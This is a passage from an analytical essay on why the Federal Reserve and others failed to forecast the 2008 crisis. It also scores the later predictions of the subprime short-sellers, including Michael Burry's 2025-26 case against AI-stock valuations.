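Much of the false comfort came from practitioners. Randall Kroszner, another governor, reported on a survey of five subprime lenders, three of which had replied. About 40 percent of the borrowers they could track had refinanced into prime loans and another 34 percent into fixed-rate subprime loans, though he acknowledged that the lenders could track only the quarter of the loans they had kept. A larger problem was that these borrowers had refinanced before lenders began withdrawing credit. The head of a large bank had also told Sandra Pianalto of the Cleveland Fed that many reported defaults on a first payment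 were really payments sent to the wrong owner of the loan. That could explain some of them, but it gave the committee a reason to discount one of the clearest signs of bad lending.

David Stockton, the Fed's research director, lowered his growth forecast for 2007 by only a quarter of a percentage point. He admitted he felt like a nervous flier who remembers that "economies, like planes, really do crash from time to time". His forecast assumed that foreclosures would have only a small effect on house prices and that little of the trouble would reach prime mortgages. He took some comfort from how little prices had moved in a market where investors bet on house prices.

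Bernanke noticed a weakness in this forecast, which had unemployment rising by 0.6 percentage points over two years. He pointed out that in the past unemployment had either stayed level or risen by more. This was good statistical reasoning, and it led him to raise his estimate of the risk of recession a little. In public that month he said the effect of subprime on the wider economy seemed "likely to be contained", as quoted by The New York Times. Later that year Senator Charles Schumer told him at a Joint Economic Committee hearing that the trouble had turned out to be a contagion.

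### Bank funding, leverage and forced sales

In the Fed's model, house prices affected the economy mainly through household wealth. When people's homes lose value, they feel poorer and spend less. If they cut spending by four cents for each dollar of lost wealth, a $50 billion loss reduces spending by $2 billion, which is trivial for the U.S. economy.

The same loss does far more damage if it falls on firms that have borrowed heavily. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $96 of debt and $4 of its own money, so its leverage is 25 to 1. If it loses $2, it has $98 of assets and $2 of its own money. To return to 25 to 1 without raising new money, it has to cut its assets to $50 by selling $48 of them or not renewing loans. If such banks bore the whole $50 billion, they would have to shrink by $1.25 trillion. This is an extreme case, since many investors borrow less and banks can sell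 new shares. But it shows why the size of the first loss is a poor guide to the eventual damage.

Forced sales then spread the loss by pushing down prices, which reduces the capital of every other firm that holds similar assets and forces some of those firms to sell too. Dudley described part of this process in March 2007, saying that when markets become volatile, investors reduce risk by selling whatever they can, including assets unrelated to the original problem. The price of corn had fallen 2 percent on the day of a stock-market drop in February.

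Banks can also run out of funding before they run out of capital. In the September 2007 transcript (Federal Reserve, 2007), Dudley explained why banks had almost stopped making each other loans longer than overnight. Many had promised to support investment vehicles that financed mortgage bonds with short-term borrowing. Those vehicles could no longer borrow, so their assets were coming back to the banks, which did not know how much cash they would need. A bank that asked for a longer loan also looked desperate, so lenders avoided it, which can stop lending even between sound banks. The staff still believed that nearly all large American banks had enough capital to absorb the returning assets.

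According to Golub and colleagues, Stockton told the same meeting that much of what had happened in financial markets did not feed directly into the staff's models. He had to estimate its effect by judgement, and he compared the situation with earlier episodes. In September 1998, during the crisis at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, the staff had forecast a sharp slowdown, but six months later they were describing an economy of "remarkable dynamism". In 1990 and 2000, they had wrongly expected the economy to avoid a recession.

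The events of 1998 seem to have made the fund managers in Chernenko and colleagues' study more cautious. The same events gave the Fed some reassurance, because the economy had recovered so quickly. Golub and colleagues found that members mentioned the hedge fund in only two meetings from 1999 to 2006. A person who lost money in 1998 probably learned a different lesson than an institution that helped to contain the damage did.

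### Was economic theory to blame?

Golub and colleagues find some truth in the claim that abstract theory blinded the Fed, but they think it too simple. Most academic models of the time had very small financial sectors or none, and the Fed rewarded many of its researchers for publishing in academic journals. But the committee itself rarely mentioned academic work. The efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all available information, does not appear in its transcripts from 1996 to 2007.

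They put more weight on routine. Members spoke in turn for a few minutes each, so a worry seldom led to a discussion. More than 60 percent of references to the staff's forecast were endorsements. Stories from business contacts came from ordinary companies about seven times as often as from financial ones. The division that supervised banks took part in only a handful of meetings between 1996 and 2007. The Fed therefore employed practitioners who examined banks but largely kept them away from the people making forecasts. MacKenzie found a similar gap between mortgage and CDO analysts at the rating agencies.

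Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz blame macroeconomics more directly in *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*. They argue that it led the committee to treat housing and finance as separate subjects, so members could not connect the events even after Lehman Brothers had failed. The two explanations overlap, because a theory can shape what people discuss without anyone naming it. In the 2005 simulation, for example, the results depended on which links the model contained.

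### The New York Fed reviews its forecasts

*The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter 2011) is the most candid official account of that failure. Simon Potter, then a senior economist at the New York Fed, compared the bank's forecast errors with those forecasters typically made between 1986 and 2006.

In October 2007 the bank's economists predicted that the economy would grow by 2.6 percent in 2008. Judging by past errors, there was a 70 percent chance that growth would be between 1.3 and 3.9 percent. By the estimate available in 2011, the economy had shrunk by 3.3 percent, 5.9 percentage points below the forecast. An April 2008 forecast of unemployment for the end of 2009 was too low by 4.4 percentage points, equivalent to more than six million people. The usual error was 0.7 points. If such errors followed a bell curve, one this large would be six standard deviations from the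 average and should practically never happen.

Part of the problem was that the margin of error was based on two unusually calm decades. The CDO analysts had made the same kind of mistake with default correlation. The New York Fed's economists stressed the risk of a bad outcome somewhat more than private forecasters did, but until the autumn of 2008 they put the chance of a recession as deep as the real one at no more than 15 percent.

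Potter identifies three main failures. The staff demanded convincing evidence that houses were overvalued before they would worry about a fall in prices. They paid little attention to new kinds of mortgage finance, partly because they assumed that markets were efficient. Until 2008, they did not appreciate how strongly financial and economic trouble could reinforce each other. He thinks complacency after the long calm was worse than any of these. In a later interview published by the Yale Program on Financial Stability (YPFS, 2022), he added that the bank's researchers had not worked productively enough with its supervisors.

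The review shows how including financial data can improve a forecast. When Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, saw its estimates of the risk, he pointed out that American shares had fallen about as much as shares in countries that later suffered depressions. Taking this into account raised the estimated chance of such a deep recession to about one in two, but by then the crisis was well under way.

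### Who warned, and of what

Several economists warned of trouble, but not all of the same kind. Robert Shiller of Yale added a chapter on housing to the 2005 edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance*. He argued that house prices had risen far beyond anything in their history and that a fall could bankrupt households and then financial institutions. He had been less worried in a 2003 paper with Karl Case, which judged a national fall in real house prices unlikely because busts in different cities would probably come at different times.

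Dean Baker, of the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, called housing a bubble in 2002. He pointed out that prices had risen much faster than rents and expected the loss of wealth to cause a recession. He was right about prices but four years early. In *Alan Greenspan's Ship of Fools*, a later article on the Fed's 2006 meetings, Baker mocks the committee for seeing no serious trouble ahead. This is a little unfair to Bies, who warned in December 2006 about the risks in mortgage bonds and CDOs.

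Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued at the Fed's annual Jackson Hole conference in August 2005 that fund managers and bankers had reason to take risks that paid steadily in most years but caused a very large loss in a rare bad one. (He is not the Rajan who tested default models.) They also had reason to take the same risks as everyone else, he said, so banks might be too short of cash to help when markets froze. His warning describes the crisis of 2007 and 2008 well, but it included no forecast of American house prices and no date.

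Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements had presented a related argument at Jackson Hole in 2003. They said that low inflation could hide dangerous growth in credit and asset prices, and that central banks should respond to it. Nouriel Roubini of New York University came closest to describing the whole sequence. In September 2006 he told an audience at the IMF that a housing bust would lead to mortgage defaults, losses on mortgage securities, a deep recession and serious trouble for financial firms. Potter concedes that analysts like Roubini judged the risk of very bad outcomes much better than the Fed's staff did.

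| | House prices would fall | Subprime bonds would fail | Banking system would seize up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiller, 2005 | Yes, as a serious risk | No | Mentioned as a possibility |
| Baker, 2002 | Yes, four years early | No | No, but expected a recession |
| Rajan, 2005 | No | No | Yes, without a date |
| Borio and White, 2003 | Only in general terms | No | In general terms, without a date |
| Roubini, 2006 | Yes | In outline | Yes, in outline |

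None of these economists worked out which tranches would fail or what protection on them should cost. Lippmann and Paulson's team did, but they said much less about the banking system. The economists reasoned mostly from theory and history, and they did better on the third kind of forecast than most people in the mortgage business.

### Bezemer's list

In the 2009 paper *"No One Saw This Coming"*, the Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer named twelve people who had foreseen the crisis. The list includes Baker, Roubini and Shiller, as well as the British economist Wynne Godley, the Australian economist Steve Keen and the broker Peter Schiff. Each had publicly predicted a housing bust that would lead to a recession, explained why, and given some idea of when. Bezemer thought many of them shared a method. They tracked debt and credit separately from the production of goods, as an accountant would, while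 standard models mostly ignored finance.

This is a useful reply to anyone who says nobody could have known, and it suggests that the problem may have been the wrong theory rather than theory itself. But the list is a weak test of forecasting skill, because Bezemer chose the names after the event. Suppose a thousand people comment regularly on the economy, and in any given period about 1 percent of them predict a crash for no good reason. When a crash comes, about ten of them will appear to have foreseen it. To show that the accounting method works, Bezemer would also have needed to count the economists who used it and missed the crisis, as well as its false alarms.

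Some people on the list have mixed later records. Keen predicted a large fall in Australian house prices, lost a public bet on it, and in 2010 walked from Canberra to Australia's highest mountain as the forfeit. Schiff warned for years of soaring inflation, which did not follow the crash. Bezemer's criteria required a forecast of recession but not of a banking collapse. His list does not include Rajan, Borio or White.

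### Why economists could not agree on house prices

In *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (2010), Kristopher Gerardi, Foote and Willen review what economists wrote about housing before the crash. They report that many economists thought fundamentals could explain the boom, and that most sceptics would not say definitely that there was a bubble. Those who did say so had often started years too early or relied on arguments that the data later contradicted. For example, some expected the worst bubbles where land was scarce, but prices also rose and fell sharply in places that were building fast. Gerardi and his colleagues conclude that the optimists were wrong but not unreasonable, because economic theory gives little guidance on the correct price of a house.

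Gallin's figures show why. If buyers are indifferent between owning and renting, a simple version of the theory gives

price ÷ yearly rent = 1 / (*c* − *g*)

Here *c* is the yearly after-inflation cost of owning, including interest, taxes and repairs, as a share of the price, and *g* is the yearly after-inflation rate at which the owner expects the house to gain value. Gallin put *c* at about 4.5 percent. If buyers expected real gains of 0.8 percent a year, the ratio should have been 27, its actual value. If they expected no gains, it should have been about 22, and houses were about 20 percent too expensive. If they expected 0.8 percent but the cost of owning rose to 5.5 percent, the ratio should have been 21.

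A change of less than a percentage point in one assumption could therefore determine whether an economist defended 2005 house prices or called them a bubble. Himmelberg, Mayer and Sinai (2005) used a more detailed version of this calculation and found little sign of a national bubble. Potter cites their work as a reason the New York Fed was calm.

This defence works well for people who were unsure but poorly for those who were confident. If theory allows prices to be right or 20 percent too high, a bank or regulator should prepare for both.

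### Credit growth as a warning sign

Since the crash, economists have tried to forecast crises without deciding what a house is worth. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, in *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012), collected data on bank lending in 14 countries from 1870 to 2008. They fitted a logit model, which turns one or more measurements into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *p* is the chance that a crisis starts in a given year, and *z* is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inflation-adjusted growth of bank loans in each of the previous five years. Faster growth raises *z* and therefore *p*.

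Credit growth was a useful signal of a coming crisis. Crises began in just under 4 percent of the years in their data. If lending had grown roughly 7 percentage points a year faster than average for five years (one standard deviation), the chance of a crisis rose by about 2.8 points, to nearly 7 percent. Given one year in which a crisis began and one in which none did, the model gave the crisis year the higher probability about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing.

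A 7 percent annual chance of a crisis is informative but of limited use to someone who has to act on it, because the average wait would be about 14 years. An investor paying 2.5 percent of the insured amount each year for protection would spend 35 percent of it over 14 years.

Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen got a stronger signal in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022) by combining credit with prices. Using data from 42 countries since 1950, they looked for three-year periods in which household debt and house prices, or business debt and share prices, had both risen unusually fast. A crisis began within the next three years about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent when neither credit nor prices had grown quickly.

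How many crises such a warning catches also depends on how often it goes off. Suppose it is on in 100 out of 1,000 yearly observations, and the 7 percent applies to all the others:

| | Crisis within three years | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| No warning | 63 | 837 | 900 |

Six in ten warnings are false alarms. The warning is on in 40 of the 103 cases that precede a crisis, or 39 percent, and in 60 of the 897 that do not, or 7 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy because they assume a 7 percent risk of a crisis whenever the warning is off. The risk is higher in years when only credit or only prices had grown fast, so there would be more missed cases. The figures also count years rather than crises, and a warning in any of the three years before a crisis would be enough to catch it.

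A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on, for the same reason that a swap can be worth buying. If a crisis costs 10 percent of a year's national output, and stricter lending rules would cut its probability from 40 to 20 percent, the rules are worth adopting if they cost less than 2 percent of output. The Fed's economists had data on both warning signs in 2005. Lehnert's slides show home mortgage debt rising by 28 percent in two years, and Gallin's show real house prices rising by about 9 percent in one. But Greenwood and colleagues estimated the 40 percent probability from data that include the crash itself, which nobody could have had in 2005.

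### Machine learning

Machine-learning methods can find combinations of warning signs that a researcher did not think to specify. But they may memorize the few past crises instead of learning what causes crises, so researchers test them on data that was not used to fit them.

Results conflict on whether machine-learning methods predict crises better than a logit model. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2019) tested several of these methods on about 45 years of data from advanced economies. The methods fitted past crises very closely, but the logit model did better when the researchers repeatedly trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. Bluwstein and colleagues (2023) used data from 17 countries between 1870 and 2016, and found that most of the machine-learning models beat the logit model on new data. The longer history may explain the difference, since it contains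 more crises to learn from, though lending in 1890 may be a poor guide to lending now.

Bluwstein and colleagues also found that their models relied most on credit growth and the yield curve, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. The risk of a crisis was greater when long-term rates were no higher than short-term ones. The Fed's committee discussed that condition in March 2007, and Kroszner mentioned it as good news because it meant that subprime borrowers could refinance into fixed-rate loans at little extra cost.

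## What the short-sellers predicted after 2008

In the spring of 2010 the journalist Al Hunt asked Alan Greenspan on Bloomberg Television about Burry's predictions. Greenspan called them a "statistical illusion", which Burry took to mean that he had just been very lucky. Greenspan added that he had sat through countless meetings with the Fed's best economists and none of them had warned of the trouble to come.

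Burry begins an article that RealClearMarkets reprinted as *I Saw a Looming Crisis, Why Not the Fed?* (2010) by quoting Greenspan's claim that "everybody missed it". He gives a good reply, which the investment newsletter The Rational Walk quotes. By Greenspan's logic, he wrote, the Fed would have invited anyone who foresaw the bubble into the room, so if nobody in the room heard a warning, nobody could have given one. Greenspan's account was also too favorable to the Fed, since he chaired the June 2005 meeting at which a staff economist estimated that houses might be 20 percent too expensive.

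But Burry's reply does not deal with luck. Someone can be the only person to predict an event and still have guessed.

### The coin-flip argument

If 1,024 people each flip a coin ten times, on average one of them gets ten heads. Lewis counted more than 13,000 hedge funds, and if each fund's manager did the same, about 13 would get ten heads. Those 13 would be no more likely than the other managers to get heads on the next flip.

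The bet against subprime was more like one unlikely coin flip than ten ordinary ones, so a single win could easily have been luck. How likely that is depends on how many unskilled managers made the same bet. Suppose that 130 of the 13,000 managers could recognize a doomed market, and that one in ten of these bet against subprime. That gives 13 skilled winners. If one in a thousand of the other managers made the bet for bad reasons, there would also be about 13 lucky winners, and half of all winners would be skilled. If one in a hundred did, there would be about 129 lucky winners, and only about 9 percent of all winners would be skilled. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

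Dated, written reasoning weakens the coin-flip argument, which depends on a large number of people guessing. Many managers were gloomy about something in 2005, but far fewer wrote down which securities would fail and when. Someone choosing at random among five markets and ten half-year periods has a 1 in 50 chance of picking the right market and period. If 13,000 managers had guessed this way, about 260 would have been right, but if only 20 had, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one was right.

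Unlike a coin flipper, an investor can also leave written reasons, which readers can check separately from the result. In his letters of autumn 2006, Burry correctly predicted the timing, the second half of 2007, and the kind of tranche that would fail. He was wrong about the effect of rising payments and in expecting bonds from 2005 to be more likely to fail than those from 2006.

Careful reasoning is still weaker evidence than it looks, because investors who were wrong often reasoned carefully too. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) illustrates that, as with Bezemer's list, a trait shared by people who succeeded may be just as common among those who failed.

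### Why people who call extreme events may forecast badly

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study management and judgement, went further than Greenspan in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), arguing that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derive this from a formal model and support it with two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts.

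A simplified version of the model shows how this can happen. Outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each forecaster sees a signal, which is the true outcome plus random noise. If the noise accounts for three quarters of the variation in the signal, the best forecast is a quarter of the signal's value, but a forecaster who overreacts predicts the full value.

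| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast when the signal is 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Typical error | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| Chance of forecasting more than 2 when the outcome is 2.5 | Less than 0.1% | 61% |

The overreacting forecaster's typical error is twice as large, but almost everyone who correctly predicts an extreme outcome will be an overreactor. Fang takes a similar view of people who make such calls. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, she warns against giving "forecaster of the year" awards to "a procession of cranks".

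Denrell (2013) reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that in experiments, people whose wild predictions came true were on average the worst forecasters. The data on professional forecasters came from the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of about 50 economists, who predict figures such as inflation and interest rates. The data ran from July 2002 to July 2005, and an outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average prediction, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). Economists who correctly predicted more of these extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The one who correctly predicted the most, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others.

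Denrell gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few to predict a rise in inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian maker of $250 jeans that could not keep up with demand. This practitioner's evidence made him the most accurate forecaster in the survey for that period, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two.

### How far the result applies to 2008

A post on the trading blog Daily Speculations argues that three years of old data are too few and that the measure of extreme forecasts is new. It also argues that the correlation of 0.53 between successful extreme forecasts and average error is partly built in, because people who often stray far from the average will usually make larger errors. The complaint about the amount of data is fair. The point about the correlation is close to Denrell and Fang's own explanation, but it does mean that the correlation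 cannot show why people strayed. Some may have had poor judgement, and others may have wanted attention.

A bigger problem is that the "extreme" outcomes were mild. If economists on average predicted inflation of 2.5 percent, 3 percent would have counted as extreme. Guessing that inflation will be half a point higher than expected has little in common with spending months studying the payment rules of mortgage bonds, and the data contain no financial crisis. Denrell's conclusion in the interview that bold successes "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" is stronger than this evidence allows.

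The study also scores single-number forecasts, while a buyer of credit default swaps needs a probability. In the simplified model, the careful forecaster who sees a signal of 4 predicts an outcome of 1, but should also give about a 12 percent chance to an outcome above 2. If a bet on that outcome breaks even at 7.5 percent, as three years of protection on a BBB-minus bond did, the careful forecaster should make it, and winning it would not be a sign of overreaction. NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang's research on the prediction of extreme events is mentioned* quotes Fang's criticism that bold predictors overestimate how likely extreme events are. Some of the short-sellers may well have done so, but protection was cheap enough to be worth buying without overestimating the risk.

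*Forecaster's Dilemma*, a 2015 paper by the statisticians Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, makes a related point that doesn't rely on psychology. It cites the attention economists received for predicting the 2008 crisis as an example of judging forecasters only after an extreme event. In the paper's simulation, each outcome is partly predictable and partly random. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, a second forecaster always predicts the long-run average, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

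| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster, but looks like the best to anyone who checks only the highest outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who knows this has a reason to exaggerate, because nobody checks the forecast if the disaster does not happen. Lerch and colleagues show that grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted, instead of by what happened, removes the bias. Judging the short-sellers this way means collecting their later predictions, including the ones that did not come true.

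### The later forecasts

The table lists well-known public forecasts that Burry, Paulson, Eisman and Kyle Bass made between 2010 and early 2023 about a market, an industry or an economy. Bass runs Hayman Capital, a Dallas hedge fund that also profited from betting against subprime bonds. Each forecast was dated before its outcome was known. Four of the 2022 entries come from headlines on Fortune's *Michael Burry* page, so their wording is the magazine's. The 2015 entry comes from Pressler's interview *Michael Burry, Real-Life Market Genius From The Big Short*, which Mises Wire's *What Does Michael Burry Say About Today's Economy and Investment Scene?* dates to 28 December. The others come from speeches, letters, posts and interviews that the financial press covered widely at the time.

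| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burry, December 2015 | Another financial crisis is looming | No banking crisis in the next four years | Too vague |
| Burry, June 2021 | Small investors face the "mother of all crashes" | The S&P 500 rose until January 2022, and by October was about 15% below its June 2021 level | Partly right |
| Burry, July 2022 | Stocks and cryptocurrencies are nowhere near the bottom | Stocks fell about 5% further and Bitcoin nearly a fifth, then both recovered | Partly right |
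| Burry, July 2022 | High inflation will last for years | US inflation fell from 9.1% to 3.0% within a year | Wrong |
| Burry, November 2022 | An extended, multiyear recession | The US economy grew in 2023 and 2024 | Wrong |
| Burry, January 2023 | "Sell" | The S&P 500 rose 17% by the end of the year | Wrong |
| Paulson, September 2010 | Buy a house | Prices fell a little until 2012, then more than doubled by 2022 | Right |
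| Paulson, September 2010 | Double-digit US inflation by 2012 | Inflation in 2012 was about 2% | Wrong |
| Paulson, May 2011 | Gold could reach $4,000 in three to five years | Gold was below $1,100 at the end of 2015 and passed $4,000 only in October 2025 | Wrong |
| Paulson, September 2022 | Falling house prices should not bring down the financial system | They did not, and prices soon rose again | Right |
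| Eisman, May 2010 | For-profit colleges are the next subprime and will suffer if the government tightens student-aid rules | Corinthian Colleges went bankrupt in 2015 and ITT closed in 2016 | Right |
| Eisman, 2019 | Canadian bank shares will fall as loan losses return to normal | Shares dropped in the 2020 pandemic but were well above their 2019 level by the end of 2021 | Wrong |
| Bass, by 2011 | Greece will default | Greece restructured its debt in March 2012 | Right |
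| Bass, 2012 | Japan will have a government-debt crisis within about two years | Japan did not default and its borrowing costs fell, although the yen weakened sharply | Wrong |
| Bass, February 2016 | The Chinese yuan will lose more than 30% | It lost about 5% by the end of the year and then recovered | Wrong |
| Bass, 2019 | Hong Kong will have to give up its fixed exchange rate with the dollar | The rate held | Wrong |

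Four of the fifteen forecasts specific enough to score were right, and nine were wrong. This hit rate is not a reliable measure of the investors' accuracy, because newspapers prefer bold predictions and Burry, who posts often, made more of the listed forecasts than the others. The list also omits trades made without a public forecast. Even so, nobody who followed all these predictions would conclude that foreseeing the subprime crash made a person reliably good at predicting other crashes.

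Burry admitted in March 2023 that he had been wrong to say "sell". One of Paulson's main funds lost about half its value in 2011, largely because he had bet that the economy and bank shares would recover quickly.

Most of the misses concern inflation, recessions and currencies, which depend on what governments and millions of other people do. Eisman's forecast about colleges was closer to the work he and Daniel had done on subprime lenders in the 1990s. He looked at how the companies earned their money, found that nearly all of it came from federal student aid, and asked what would happen if the aid became harder to get. This suggests that the short-sellers did better when they could inspect contracts and accounts, but the pattern is not strong. Eisman was wrong about Canadian banks, an industry he knew how to analyse, and Paulson's advice to buy a house proved right even though it was a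 forecast about the whole market.

An investor with a poor record of predictions can still have a good record of bets, which is why Taleb and Tetlock's distinction between prediction and exposure matters here. Lewis reports in *Boomerang* (2011) that Bass had bought protection on Greek government debt for about 0.11 percent of the insured amount a year. Three years of premiums would have cost $3,300 for each $1 million insured, and the swaps eventually paid about $785,000. One such payout would cover the premiums on more than two hundred similar bets that failed.

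### Burry's case against the AI boom

The most closely watched later forecast is Burry's claim that the boom in AI shares is a bubble. In November 2025 his firm disclosed options to sell 5 million shares of Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and 1 million shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. The shares were worth $1.1 billion, which many reports mistook for the size of his bet. Burry said he had paid $9.2 million for the Palantir options, which cost $1.84 a share and let him sell at $50 until January 2027. Palantir's shares were worth about $182 each at the end of September 2025.

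This was a long shot, much like Cornwall's trades. The options would expire worthless unless Palantir fell by more than 70 percent. If the shares fell to $25, each option would pay $25, so the trade would break even on average if such a fall had about a 7 percent chance of happening. Burry could therefore have bought the options without thinking such a fall was likely.

That same month Burry stopped managing money for outside investors and started a newsletter on Substack. He has since explained his reasons, the best known of which concerns depreciation, the accounting rule that spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips and charge part of the cost against profit each year. Burry thinks they assume too long a useful life for the chips. He estimated that this would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028,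 according to *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang* (Duprey, 2026).

Duprey gives the example of $10 billion of chips. Spread over six years, they cost $1.67 billion a year, and spread over three years they cost $3.33 billion a year. The total is the same, so the choice affects only when the cost appears. If the chips really last six years, the six-year schedule is accurate. If they are useless after three, the company will have overstated its profit by $5 billion and will have to write off the remaining $5 billion.

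The main objection is that old chips can keep earning money after better ones arrive. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that its customers' depreciation schedules of four to six years reflected how long the chips stayed in use. The two sides disagree about how much a five-year-old chip can earn, which economic theory cannot settle.

Burry also objects to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. If a chipmaker puts $1 billion into a data-center company that spends it on chips, the chipmaker reports $1 billion of sales although no money has come from outside. This is harmless if the data-center company later finds enough paying users, but until then the sales overstate demand. IT之家 (2026), drawing on Business Insider, reports in the Chinese technology news article *"大空头"迈克尔·伯里谈AI股暴跌* that he has also criticized AI companies for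 heavy borrowing and for liabilities that do not appear on their balance sheets.

Some of the companies' accounts support his concern about spending. In the year to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in, mainly because of AI, after a surplus of $14.8 billion the year before. But its cloud-computing revenue grew by 39 percent in the latest quarter and Microsoft's by 48 percent, so customers were buying much of the new capacity.

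### A year of rising prices, then a fall

The market went against him for almost a year. Nvidia shares were worth about $187 at the end of September 2025, the date of his firm's disclosed holdings, and peaked at nearly $240 in early October 2026. Someone who shorted them at the first price would have been down by more than a quarter at the peak.

AI shares began to fall on 7 October. By 19 November, IT之家 reports, Nvidia was about 42 percent below its 6 October peak. CoreWeave and Nebius, which build data centers and rent out Nvidia's chips, were down about 55 and 65 percent. The next day Nvidia traded at $135.13, and CoreWeave briefly fell below $40, its IPO price in March 2025, according to *AI股急瀉 「沽神」布瑞稱曾對輝達財務問題發警示*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. "I tried to warn you all," Burry wrote, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'I Tried to Warn You All'* (2026).

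Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Its shares had fallen 28 percent since the end of September 2025, so investors were paying a little over a third as much for each dollar of revenue. They had evidently come to doubt that the growth or the profit margins would last.

In 2006, the loans in Burry's pools were going bad while the market price of protection on them fell. In November 2026 the situation was reversed, because the share prices had collapsed while sales at the company most exposed to his argument were still doubling. A fall in prices shows that other investors have moved towards his view, but not that it is correct.

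His separate claims therefore need separate scores:

| Claim | Evidence by late November 2026 | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius is a picture of a boom at its peak (12 August 2026) | Shares fell 67%, from $259 that day to $84.75 on 20 November | Right so far |
| Nvidia's growth will slow and its margins narrow (11 November 2026) | Latest revenue up 103%, but this was for a quarter that had already ended | Too early |
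| Big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion | The forecast covers 2026 to 2028 | Too early |
| Higher borrowing costs will hurt companies that build data centers with debt | Protection on Oracle's debt costs four times as much as a year ago | Partly supported |

The cause of the fall is also disputed. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and investors worried that a Congress under Democratic control would be less friendly to AI companies. Burry replied that anyone who blamed the fall on Huang's private life and politics was not thinking deeply enough. Prices had already been falling for five weeks when Huang resigned, which partly supports Burry but does not show that depreciation or circular financing started the fall.

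Burry's profits are harder to determine. *Michael Burry Buys (NASDAQ: NVDA) Calls As A Hedge* (Prior, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he bought options that would gain if Nvidia's shares rose, which he described as a hedge, and added to his bets against Oracle, Palantir, Nebius and the machinery maker Caterpillar. *Michael Burry Cuts Nvidia Puts by 75% Before Stock's 31% Rally*, a blog post by Mark (2026), reports that he sold most of his options against Nvidia before the shares rose by almost a third. The sale would have been well timed, but it would also have left him with a much smaller bet on any later fall.

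*Michael Burry Is Almost All Long* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by 25 November Burry described himself as "temporarily almost entirely long", meaning that he owned shares instead of betting against them, and had about a quarter of his money in cash. A German financial site went further with the headline *Michael Burry wechselt die Seiten* (2026) ("Michael Burry changes sides"), and reported that he was now betting on Nvidia. He may have thought that the shares had fallen too far, which is compatible with expecting trouble later. But the change makes his forecasts hard to score, because a forecaster who is bearish in August and bullish in November can point to one or the other whatever happens next.

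Burry also called short-selling ordinary shares "asymmetric the wrong way". Someone who shorts a share at $100 can gain at most $100 but can lose any amount if the price keeps rising. The swaps of 2005 carried the opposite risk, with a small fixed cost and a large possible gain.

Similar swaps exist on the debt of AI companies, and they were cheap until recently. In November Burry urged his readers to study an essay on them by a former bank analyst who writes as "Groundbreaker". Five years of protection on Oracle's debt cost 0.76 percent of the insured amount per year in November 2025 and 3.16 percent a year later. For CoreWeave the price was 11.45 percent. The essay converts the two higher prices into a 23 percent chance that Oracle will default within five years and a 61 percent chance that CoreWeave will. These are the break-even probabilities from the formula used earlier for mortgage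 bonds, assuming lenders lose 60 percent in a default. Oracle's November 2025 price implies only about a 6 percent chance.

These figures probably overstate the true chance of default, because sellers of protection charge extra for bearing the risk. An investor who agreed with Burry in November 2025 could have insured Oracle's debt for about a quarter of what it cost a year later, and would already have a paper profit, although Oracle had not missed a payment.

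## Research on when experience beats formal models

One crash with a handful of winners is too little evidence to show whether practical experience generally produces better forecasts than a formal model. Economists and philosophers argued about this long before 2008, and psychologists have run more than a hundred direct comparisons. Much of the confusion comes from assuming that acting well in a market and forecasting its direction are the same ability.

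### Hayek and the "man on the spot"

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, made the classic economic case for practical knowledge as part of an argument against central planning. He pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. A planner who works from statistics must therefore leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who also needs prices because he cannot see the rest of the economy. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it without having to know why.

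This argument is about who should make decisions, and it provides little evidence about who forecasts best. A shipper who fills an empty hold profits from knowing that the hold is empty, without having to predict the shipping market.

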